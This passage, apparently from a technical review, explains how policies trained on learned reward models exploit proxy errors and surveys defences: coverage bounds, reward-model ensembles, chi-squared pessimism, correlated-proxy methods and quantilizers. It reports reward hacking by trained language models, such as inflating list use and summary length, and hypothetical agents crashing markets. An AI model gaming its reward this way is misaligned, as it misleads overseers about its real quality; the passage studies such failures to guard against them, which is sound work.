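A low average error on the comparisons does not guarantee a low error under a new policy. According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), optimisation can concentrate on answers where the error is large and positive. The new policy's error therefore depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the answers that policy gives. Suppose that the data come from a reference policy, that all scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the mean absolute error on the data is 0.01. The new policy's mean absolute error is found by weighting each answer's error by how many times as often the new policy gives that answer as the reference policy does. If no answer becomes more than 100 times as common, the mean error is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1. This bound is uninformative, because no error on this scale can exceed 1.

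The new policy can reach that bound. For example, a reward model with an average error of 0.01 on the data might be exactly right about 99 per cent of the answers and off by 1 on the rest. A policy that gives only answers from that 1 per cent then has a mean error of 1. If the reward model were instead off by 0.01 on every answer, the new policy's mean error would be 0.01, whatever answers it gave.

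Squared errors distinguish the two. Let m be the mean squared error on the data, and let C be the new policy's average probability ratio (its chi-squared divergence plus 1), known as its coverage coefficient. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

mean error under the new policy ≤ √(C × m).

In the example, C is 100 for the policy that gives only the rare answers. When the errors are concentrated on those answers, m is 0.01 and the bound is 1. When the errors are evenly spread, m is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.1.

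Ordinary optimisation easily reaches such ratios. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer up to n times as likely, so choosing the best of 100 answers is enough to make the first bound useless in this example. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of only 3.6 from the original, but a coverage coefficient of about 50.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently small error in the reward model on the data guarantees low regret if the data give every action in every situation a nonzero probability. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best available. But for any fixed level of error, low regret is not guaranteed if a bad policy's situations and actions together make up a small enough share of the data. Some reward model then has an error no higher than that level but still gives the bad policy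 the highest score.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, which the data cover evenly. The best is worth 0.9 and the worst is worth 0. A reward model that is right about 999 of them but gives the worst a score of 1 has a mean error of 0.001, and an agent that maximises this score loses 0.9. To rule out this loss, the designer needs a mean error below 0.0009, because the errors on the best and worst answers must add up to at least 0.9 before the worst can score as high as the best. With a million possible answers, which is still far fewer than a language model has, the mean error would have to be below 0.0000009.

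Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training includes a KL penalty. These worst-case results show that held-out error can't rule out a reward model with these problems, but not that training on real comparisons would produce one. A designer who relies on held-out error is therefore also assuming something about how reward models generalise.

### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can look for doubtful scores by training several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models should agree where the data determine the score well, and may differ elsewhere.

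The agent can then maximise the lowest score that any member gives, or the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement. Coste and colleagues use λ times the variance as the penalty. The table shows how these rules work with five invented reward models and λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer that fools four models | 4, 4, 3, 4, −5 | 2 | −5 | −4.2 |
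| Decent answer | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 4 from each | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Given only the first two answers, an agent that uses the mean picks the bad one, but both cautious rules avoid it. No rule helps with the third. The lowest score is a safe estimate only if at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. The members must also share a zero point, since adding 10 to one member's scores for a prompt changes none of its predictions but can change which member gives the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this by training each member to keep its scores close to zero.

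Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five proxy reward models against a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Their main proxies had 44 million parameters. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. In some experiments, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

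Using an ensemble to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers gave a final gold score up to about 30 per cent higher than the average for a single reward model, or about 75 per cent higher with noisy labels. (The paper's abstract gives the largest improvement as 70 per cent.) The gold score did not decline over this range under either cautious rule, but with noisy labels it eventually declined under the plain mean. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and this noticeably lowered the gold score.

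Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 for every task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, especially those that didn't share pretraining.

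Ensembles of reward models were more useful when their members were pretrained separately. On summaries, a policy that chose its answers with one of the largest reward models beat the original policy 85.3 per cent of the time, as judged by an even larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90 per cent with one whose members were pretrained separately.

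Even the separately pretrained ensembles had faults that training exploited. In one set of human comparisons, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about 50 per cent of the model's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training with a single member of the ensemble had largely the same effects, so disagreement between members did little to reveal the faults.

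The members of an ensemble make the same mistakes because they learn from the same data, which leave the same questions unanswered. Suppose people compare summaries of 20 to 40 words and slightly prefer the longer ones. Five reward models might learn to add 0.09, 0.095, 0.1, 0.105 and 0.11 points per word. They nearly agree about a 30-word summary, but their scores for a 400-word summary range from 36 to 44. If the longer summary is really worth −10, even the lowest score is too high by 46. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to express uncertainty about close decisions but too little about cases far from the training data, where every member may extend the same pattern.

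Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how they measured true utility. If the gold model overrates lists, the extra points count as true utility rather than error. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of a related problem. When the judge was a reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, they saw less decline than when it was PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't learned from those comparisons.

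An ensemble takes less compute when its members are one reward model with several final layers and share everything else. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that this method achieves gold scores similar to those of three separate models, using a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion. Members that share this much may well miss even more of the same mistakes than separate models do, and a gold score from a related model is a weak test for that.

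### Pessimism with a guarantee

An agent can penalise policies for poor coverage instead of measuring disagreement. Let w(π) = √(C(π) × m) be the coverage bound on the mean error of a policy π. The policy's true utility is then at least V(π) − w(π), so a pessimistic agent chooses the policy with the highest lower bound.

This rule limits the agent's loss to 2w(π*), where π* is the best policy, just as a constant bound of c on the error limits it to 2c. If m is 0.0001 and the best policy has a coverage coefficient of 25, then w(π*) is 0.05 and the agent loses at most 0.1, however badly the data cover the other policies. An agent that simply maximises V doesn't have this guarantee, since it might choose a policy with a coverage coefficient of 10,000, for which the error bound is 1.

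Comparisons, unlike scores, don't provide a direct measurement of m. But if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the reward model can represent the true utility, m is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee based on coverage. If an agent maximises the reward model without pessimism, the number of comparisons needed generally depends on the worst-covered policy it could choose. With suitable pessimism, that number depends only on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match. A suitably pessimistic agent is also never much worse than the reference policy, because the reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1.

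They show that a KL penalty is too weak to give this second guarantee, and use chi-squared divergence instead. Under a KL penalty, the factor by which the best policy multiplies an answer's probability grows exponentially with the answer's score V, but under a chi-squared penalty it grows only linearly. In the chi-squared case, the factor is proportional to V − τ when V is above a threshold τ, which depends on the strength of the penalty, and is zero when V is below it.

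Suppose half of a base model's answers are ordinary and score 0.4, and nearly all the rest are good and score 0.6. One in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1. The table shows how often the optimised policy gives the worthless answer when each penalty allows the same shift from ordinary to good answers:

| Good answers per ordinary answer | Worthless answers with a KL penalty | Worthless answers with a chi-squared penalty |
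|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.035% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 66% | 0.06% |

A chi-squared penalty can still fail if it is weak enough, because τ eventually rises above 0.6 and only the worthless answer remains.

Huang and colleagues build this penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by the logarithm of its probability ratio. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, adds the ratio itself to the logarithm, a one-line change to the code. They prove that it gives the second kind of guarantee, but they compare it with DPO on only one summarisation task, so the case for it is mainly theoretical.

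The same idea works without any training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-n sampling can be as good as any method if the data satisfy a strict form of coverage and the designer tunes n. Strict coverage limits the probability ratio for every answer the target policy might give, whereas chi-squared methods need only a limit on the average ratio. The paper's alternative, inference-time pessimism, draws many answers from the base model and accepts or rejects them so that the result follows the chi-squared formula. In theory and in the paper's experiments, generating more answers eventually made best-of-n worse but did not harm the pessimistic method.

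These guarantees all concern the utility that explains the annotators' choices. If annotators consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the Bradley–Terry model treats confidence as part of U, and more comparisons only make the estimate of that preference more precise. The choices may also fit no utility function, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences need not fit a utility function, covering only the target policy is no longer enough.

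### Using uncertainty during training

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) presents a method for estimating how reliable a reward model's scores are while a policy is training. The method uses conformal prediction, which looks at a model's errors on held-out cases and sets an interval wide enough to cover, say, 90 per cent of them. It then adjusts each answer's influence on training according to the uncertainty of its score. On three preference datasets, the preprint reports better calibration and less reward hacking than standard training.

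The usual guarantee for conformal intervals assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. But the distribution of a policy's answers changes during training, so intervals that are right for 90 per cent of the original answers could be wrong for most of the answers the policy eventually prefers.

The preprint *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus a weighted sum of two measures of uncertainty. One is disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates, and the other is disagreement among annotators. In a grid world with three traps that offered a deceptive reward, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6 per cent, from about 4,290 to 274.

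This is weak evidence about reward models for chatbots, because the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models, and the annotators were also simulated. One annotator gave stable estimates near the true penalty for a trap, one mildly favoured traps, and one scored them erratically, so the annotators disagreed exactly where the proxy was wrong. The preprint also assumes that the expected error stays below a bound that rises with the uncertainty. That assumption would fail for an error that every model and annotator shared. The preprint's figures are hard to reconcile, since another table gives 10 trap visits for the same method, grid size and number of episodes. In a separate comparison, the agent's true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but remained negative.

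When an action's estimated value is negative, the formula wrongly raises its score for being uncertain. For example, if uncertainty doubles the divisor, the score rises from −10 to −5. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, as the ensemble methods do, avoids this.

### Errors that help training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that when training gradually raises the probability of well-rewarded answers, a larger error is not always worse. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes the policy towards an answer in proportion to the answer's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Training can therefore push the policy more strongly towards a mediocre answer that is already common than towards an excellent one that is rare.

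Suppose a policy gives a bad answer worth 0 with probability 0.89, a mediocre one worth 0.5 with probability 0.1, and an excellent one worth 1 with probability 0.01. Its average reward is 0.06. Training on the true utility pushes towards the mediocre answer with a strength of 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.06) = 0.044 and towards the excellent one with a strength of 0.01 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.0094. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01. Training then pushes slightly away from the mediocre answer, and the push towards the excellent one rises to 0.0099. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can stall training on the true utility for an arbitrarily long time, so understating their value can speed up progress.

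Other errors make little difference. If an answer's proxy reward is below the policy's initial average, training generally moves away from it, and exactly how low the reward is rarely matters. An error on an answer that the initial policy almost never gives also has little effect, at least for a while. The coverage results locate the danger in rare answers because they allow for any policy the agent might reach, whereas this result concerns what gradual training does in a limited time. The proof requires the answer's initial probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training continues. In the paper's units, with answer features of length 1, each extra unit of training time divides the limit by about 22,000.

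The theory covers only a simple kind of policy, a single prompt and exactly calculated training steps. To test whether it applies in practice, Shang and colleagues devised versions of held-out accuracy that give more weight to mistakes that are harmful according to the theory. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen language models, these measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. The measures depend on the initial policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can get different ratings depending on which policy developers train with it.

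## Assuming a minimum correlation between proxy and true reward

A designer who can't describe a proxy's errors in detail may still be willing to estimate, with a single number, how well the proxy matches the true utility overall. Researchers have worked out how far an agent can safely pursue the proxy if it assumes that number is correct.

### Rewards as directions

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, express the match between proxy and true reward as an angle. For an agent with a finite number of possible situations and actions, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each action in each situation. Another list, the policy's occupancy measure, records how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the policy's expected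 total reward.

Each policy is therefore a point in space, and the possible policies together fill a shape with flat sides and corners. A reward function is a direction, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. θ is the angle between the directions of U and V, after removing any part of either reward that doesn't affect how policies compare. If θ is zero, U and V rank all policies in the same order. If θ is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the direction of V also raises U.

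An agent that raises V as fast as it can will move in a straight line until it reaches a side of the shape, then slide along that side in whichever direction still raises V. It may meet many sides, and V rises more slowly along each one than along the last. If the agent slides in a direction more than 90 degrees from that of U, U falls while V keeps rising.

Suppose θ is at most 30 degrees and both rewards have length 1. The table follows an invented path and shows the change per unit of distance:

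| Part of the path | Change in V | Change in U, worst case | Change in e, worst case | Change in U, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the shape | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Along the first side | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Along the second side | 0.3 | −0.22 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

On this scale, the error grows by at most 2 sin(θ/2) per unit of distance, which is 0.52 for 30 degrees. This limit comes from the angle and can't be found from a measure of distance alone. The angle doesn't determine the size of U, however, so the error figure depends on having put U and V on the same scale.

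### Stopping before the true utility can fall

Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step is safe if the gain in V, divided by the distance between the old and new occupancy measures, is at least sin θ times the length of V. U then doesn't fall for any true utility within θ of the proxy. If the ratio is smaller, U falls for at least one of them. The agent should therefore stop just before the first step whose ratio is too small. With θ at 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so the agent in the table slides along the first side but not the second.

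Because V rises ever more slowly along such a path, no later step would pass the test either. The stopping point is therefore the best point on the path when each point is judged by its least favourable U. Karwowski and colleagues also give a formula for the highest worst-case value that any policy can achieve. It subtracts from V a penalty proportional to tan θ and to the component of the occupancy measure perpendicular to V.

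To see how often U rises and then falls, they ran simulations in small grid worlds, branching trees and worlds with random transitions. For each world they drew two random reward functions, used one as U, and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles, so the blends covered a wide range of angles. U ended below an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results. That figure depends on how they made the proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail.

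The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but the agent lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Karwowski and colleagues were surprised that the loss was so large. In about four fifths of the results, the agent would have reached its highest U by maximising V all the way, so stopping early could only lose reward. The rule stops the agent as soon as one possible U would fall, even though most of the others would still rise, as in the table's last row. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

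In these tests the experimenters generated both rewards, so they could calculate θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that in practice a designer might estimate it from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly from an expensive source of true values such as expert judgement. If the designer sets θ too high, the agent stops too soon, but U still doesn't fall. If the designer sets it too low, the agent may in the worst case do as badly as one that just maximises V. For example, an agent with θ set to 10 degrees would accept any step that gains at least 0.17, so it would move along the second side in the table and could lose 0.22 for each unit of distance.

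### A correlation on familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues measure how well a proxy V matches the true reward U only on behaviour that the designer has seen or imagined. They call V an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with U is a positive number r over the situations and actions that a reference policy visits. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so an r of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees and an r of 0.5 to 60 degrees. But here each situation is weighted by how often the reference policy reaches it.

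This assumption fits how people choose proxies. In the traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars behave roughly as human drivers do. The assumption also fits reward models, since a model that predicts human judgements well on the answers it was trained on should correlate with U on those answers.

Laidlaw and colleagues also use the reference policy as the threshold for reward hacking, which they define as optimising an r-correlated proxy and ending up with a lower U than the reference policy. This definition excludes cases where the proxy was never reasonable, such as V = −U, and cases where an agent does only moderately well but still beats the reference policy. An earlier definition required a safe proxy to be equivalent to the true reward up to scale, a condition that hardly any real proxy meets.

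Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises

V(π) − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of V under the reference policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. A lower r means a larger penalty for departing from the reference policy. To estimate the divergence, ORPO trains a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalising changes in occupancy gave better true reward in all their environments than penalising changes in the actions chosen, and that chi-squared divergence was usually less sensitive than KL divergence to the size of the penalty.

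### The worst true utility at a given correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an agent that knows r and nothing else. The agent considers every reward function that has correlation r with V under the reference policy, and chooses the policy whose lowest score under any of them is highest. This is worst-case choice again, but here a single number, r, defines the set of candidate reward functions.

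Shift and scale U and V so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. If g is the new policy's average V, then its average U is at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

This follows from splitting U into two parts, U = rV + √(1 − r²)W, where W is everything in U that V doesn't capture. Under the reference policy, W has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with V. The new policy's average of the first part is r × g. W is unknown, but the new policy can change its average only by departing from the reference policy. The square of the total departure is χ². Raising the average of V by g accounts for g² of this, and the remaining χ² − g² could lower the average of W by as much as √(χ² − g²).

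The table shows the guaranteed change in U for three policies that each raise V by 2 standard deviations:

| Correlation r | χ² = 4 | χ² = 5 | χ² = 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.36 | −2.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −7.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | −0.35 | −8.94 |

The guarantee is positive when r² is greater than 1 − g²/χ². This requires r to be above about 0.45 when χ² is 5, and above 0.98 when χ² is 104. When χ² is 4, the smallest possible value for this gain, any positive correlation is enough, because the policy has changed only in the way needed to raise V.

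Subtracting the guaranteed U from g gives an upper bound on the error. In the middle column, the error is at most 0.64 if r is 0.9, 1.87 if r is 0.5 and 2.35 if r is 0.3. These errors are in standard deviations, so converting them to nails would also require the mean and standard deviation of U under the reference policy.

ORPO has a similar formula, but its penalty weight changes much less with r. In standardised units, that weight is √(1 − r²), which rises only from 0.44 to 0.99 as r falls from 0.9 to 0.1. In the max-min method, the weight relative to the proxy is √(1 − r²)/r, which rises from 0.48 to 9.9 over the same range.

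### Results in five simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, rerunning ORPO themselves. The traffic task is the simulation already described. In the pandemic task, the proxy omits the political damage from restrictions. In the blood glucose task, the proxy is the expected cost to the patient, while the true utility is based on blood sugar. In the tomato task, the proxy is the number of plants watered plus a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the chatbot task, a language model with 70 million parameters provides the proxy, and one with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true utility.

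| Task | U of reference policy | U with ORPO | U with max-min | Worst case with max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −63 |
| Blood glucose (U in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −0.1 |

The max-min policy improved on the reference policy in all five tasks. ORPO did so in four and had higher true utility than the max-min policy in three. In the pandemic task, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition. Liu and colleagues add that ORPO's usual procedure uses the true reward to choose its setting, which a designer without access to U can't do.

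The last column is less encouraging. It gives the lowest U consistent with the assumed r, in standard deviations relative to the reference policy. All five figures are negative, so the method guaranteed no improvement in any task, although the actual U improved in every one. An agent that simply copied the reference policy would have a worst case of exactly 0. A method that really found the best worst case could therefore never score below 0, which suggests that training fell well short of that maximum or that the estimates of χ² were poor. (ORPO's worst cases were lower still, at about −19,600 in traffic.)

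A second version of the max-min method assumes that U is a weighted sum of known features. It achieved a higher true utility than the first version in the traffic and pandemic tasks, at −675 and −9.9. The worst cases were positive, at 0.20 and 0.65, when U could use only the proxy's features. When Liu and colleagues instead allowed the features in the true utility, such as commuting time or political cost, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. A designer who forgets a feature would therefore get a guarantee that doesn't hold.

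### Training with the wrong correlation

In four of the tasks, Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9. Each task has only one actual correlation, so at least eight of the nine values were wrong. In 23 of the 36 runs, the policy ended with lower true utility than the reference policy: four in the tomato task, seven in traffic, and six each in the pandemic and blood glucose tasks. ORPO, run with penalties matched to the same values of r, ended with lower true utility than the reference policy in 21 of 36 runs. Liu and colleagues note that these penalties covered a narrower range than ORPO would normally search.

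Assuming too high a correlation r removes the guarantee, so some failures at high r are expected. With r at 0.9, the traffic policy scored −1,337, below the reference policy's −1,004. Assuming too low a correlation should only make the agent more cautious and keep it closer to the reference policy, but in the pandemic and blood glucose tasks, the policies trained at the six lowest values of r all did worse than the reference policy. With r at 0.1, the blood glucose policy scored −169 thousand, compared with −80 thousand for the reference policy.

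The traffic results also suggest a problem with training. If the correlation were 0.9, the policy trained for 0.9 would have a worst case of about −9,330, while the one trained for 0.3 would have a worst case of −22. If the first policy had maximised the worst case at 0.9, no other policy could do better there. The results therefore reflect the difficulty of the optimisation as much as the effect of assuming the wrong correlation.

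### Where the correlation comes from

To choose r for their main results, Liu and colleagues trained a policy at each of several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. This procedure needs no true rewards, and in the four tasks with published results for all nine values it led to the best or second-best true utility. In the tomato task, however, an r of 0.2 had the best worst-case score, but they used 0.4. The policy trained at 0.2 did spend about 200 times as long as the one trained at 0.4 in situations that the reference policy never reached, and the worst-case scores leave those situations out.

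Choosing r in this way can't show that it is right, because the actual correlation between U and V doesn't depend on which value gives a better guarantee. For any fixed policy that raises V, the guaranteed U increases with r, so comparing the scores also favours optimistic assumptions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to select r when it is unknown. They suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4, based on the tomato and traffic tasks. In the pandemic and blood glucose tasks, the policies trained at those values did much worse than the reference policy.

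They also describe how to estimate r from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour with known true rewards. A designer can calculate the sample correlation and its confidence interval, using Fisher's z-transformation, and give the agent the lower end of the interval. If the sample correlation is 0.5, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73 with 30 independent labels, and from 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000. The policy with g = 2 and χ² = 5 needs an r above about 0.45, so even 1,000 labels would be only just enough to guarantee an improvement.

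The interval also assumes that the data are close to normal, and rare, very large errors violate that assumption. In the earlier example in which one score in a thousand was faulty, the true correlation between U and V is only 0.30. But a sample of 1,000 actions often contains no faulty scores, and the sample correlation is then exactly 1.

An agent that has seen no true values can't estimate r, because for any correlation there are candidates for U that fit the scores it has seen. A second proxy helps only if the agent assumes something about how the two proxies' errors are related. In the earlier example of two proxies, the same scores imply an r of 0.71 if the errors are independent and 0.5 if they have a covariance of 0.5.

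Liu and colleagues also suggest, for future work, a method that avoids choosing a single value of r. For each r, the agent would calculate how far each policy's worst case falls short of the best possible worst case at that r. It would then choose the policy whose largest shortfall, over all values of r, is smallest.

### Situations the reference policy never reaches

Even a correct r limits the proxy's error only on actions the reference policy takes, and the limit is looser for rarer actions. In standardised units, the average squared error under the reference policy is 2(1 − r). If the policy takes an action in some situation a fraction p of the time, the error there is therefore at most √(2(1 − r)/p). For an r of 0.9, this limit is about 4.5 standard deviations for something the policy does once in a hundred steps and about 450 for something it does once in a million, and there is no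 limit for something it never does.

Suppose the nail factory's staff never cut wire. The correlation between straight pieces and nails over their working days could be 0.99, and would stay 0.99 whether wire was worthless, harmful or better than nails. A policy of cutting wire has infinite chi-squared divergence from the staff's behaviour, so Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it, and the worst case is unlimited. The angle used by Karwowski and colleagues covers wire because it doesn't weight situations by how often anyone has visited them. For the same reason, a designer can't determine the angle from the factory's records.

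An agent that penalises chi-squared divergence should avoid unvisited situations, provided it can recognise them. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's policies still spent about 0.04 per cent of their time in such situations in the traffic task and 0.025 per cent in the tomato task. They attribute this to the original method training its discriminator too little. With more training, the figures fell to about 0.02 and 0.003 per cent, and the max-min policies spent no measurable time there in the traffic task and 0.001 per cent in the tomato task.

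Even a small fraction of unvisited situations can matter, because the published worst cases leave them out. If the worst of them in the tomato task were worth −1,000,000, the max-min policy's worst case would drop from −1.4 to about −11, and ORPO's to about −250. In the pandemic and blood glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no unvisited situations for any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed them.

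## Staying close to behaviour already trusted

An agent can avoid unfamiliar actions by choosing only among those that someone trusted might take. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. It limits the expected harm from a faulty proxy without any model of the faults.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

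A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under trusted behaviour. It ranks the actions by V and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it ends up picking the highest-scoring action with nonzero base probability.

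MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. A maximiser might crash the market without regard for the consequences. If human traders rarely do anything that would crash it, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will rarely do so either.

How rarely depends on q. The actions that the agent keeps have a total base probability of q, so it multiplies their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's. (The same inequality limited a reward model's error when no answer became more than 100 times as common.)

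Suppose the staff of the nail factory cause a serious accident, with a cost of 1, on one day in 1,000. Their expected cost is 0.001 a day. With q = 0.01, the agent's expected cost is at most 0.1 a day. With q = 0.001, it is at most 1, so the bound no longer rules out an accident every day. The agent would cause an accident every day if the staff's accident days were also their highest-scoring days.

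The bound covers harms that nobody has thought of, as long as trusted behaviour rarely causes them. It also covers handing the job to a maximiser, which might be an easy way to get a good score. If the staff would do this once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it at most once in 10,000. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, expresses doubt that a quantilizer would generally build successors that are also quantilizers.

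### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that quantilizers give the best possible guarantee under certain conditions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates these conditions. In the simplest case, the proxy never understates the true utility, so e is never negative, and the average of e under the base distribution is at most k. A quantilizer's expected true utility is then at least its average V minus k/q.

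No other strategy can guarantee more. If a strategy makes some action 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the designer cannot rule out that the whole error falls on that action. If k is 0.001 and the action has a probability of 0.001 under the base distribution, the error there could be 1. The strategy takes the action 10 per cent of the time, so its expected error would then be 0.1. Any strategy whose largest increase is a factor of 100 has the same worst case. Among these strategies, the quantilizer has the highest average V, because it makes the best-scoring actions 100 times as likely and never takes the rest.

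Best-of-100 sampling also makes no action more than 100 times as likely. If scores are normally distributed, the action it selects scores an average of 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

A strategy that takes any action outside the base distribution has no guarantee. In the forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey points out that this applies to many attempts to combine imitation with optimisation. For example, an agent might add a bonus for humanlike actions to V and choose the action with the highest total. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, the base distribution gives each exact action a probability of zero, so the error at the chosen action could be arbitrarily large.

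The guarantee also weakens quickly if the proxy can understate the true utility, because understatements can cancel out overstatements in the average. If the proxy can understate by up to c, the bound on the expected error rises from k/q to k/q + c(1/q − 1). With k = 0.001, q = 0.01 and c = 1, it rises from 0.1 to 99.1. A designer can avoid this by limiting the average overstatement instead of the average error.

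Even then, the agent may do worse than the people it learned from. Suppose the staff spend one day in ten servicing the machines. The proxy scores those days at zero, so the agent never chooses them. *When to use quantilization* lists what a designer must assume, including that the agent won't make large, unmeasured benefits less frequent.

Other assumptions favour other strategies. Carey shows that if overstatements have a fixed limit but understatements have none, either maximising V or plain imitation gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes this last case as the best fit for a fully autonomous agent, whose actions could have very large unforeseen effects, good or bad.

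### When people respond to the agent

The bound takes the base distribution's expected cost as fixed, but that cost may change once an optimiser makes the choices. In the comments on *When to use quantilization*, a reader raised the case of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. A school could apply the method by hiring at random from the teachers above some threshold. Carey replied that this works best if the amount of "counterfeit performance" among the teachers is fixed and finite, but that it might not be, because every teacher might exploit the tests as much as possible.

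For example, if five teachers in 1,000 coach their students to the test, and the school hires from the top 100, at most 5 per cent of the teachers it hires will be coaches. Once the teachers learn of the rule, 300 of them might start coaching, and they could fill the top 100. The rate in the school's records from the year before would still be five in 1,000.

### Quantilizing at every step

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of T steps can make a sequence of actions (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution.

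Suppose a furnace explodes if the staff run it too hot for six shifts in a row. They run it too hot on one shift in ten, independently of the other shifts, so the chance of six in a row is one in a million. If running it too hot also produces the most nails, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do so on every shift, and the furnace will explode.

If the agent instead quantilizes over complete plans for the six shifts, again with q = 0.1, the chance of an explosion is at most one in 100,000. Quantilizing each shift separately would give the same protection if q were about 0.68 per shift, but that leaves little room for improvement. The problem is milder if the harm from each shift is separate and earlier choices don't affect later ones, because the total expected harm is then at most 1/q times what the staff would have caused over the same period.

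Choosing complete plans is difficult because the agent has to compare many of them to find the best few. A sequence of individually ordinary actions can also lead to a situation that the staff have never faced. Their records then contain no information about what they would do next or how much harm it would cause.

### Choosing q

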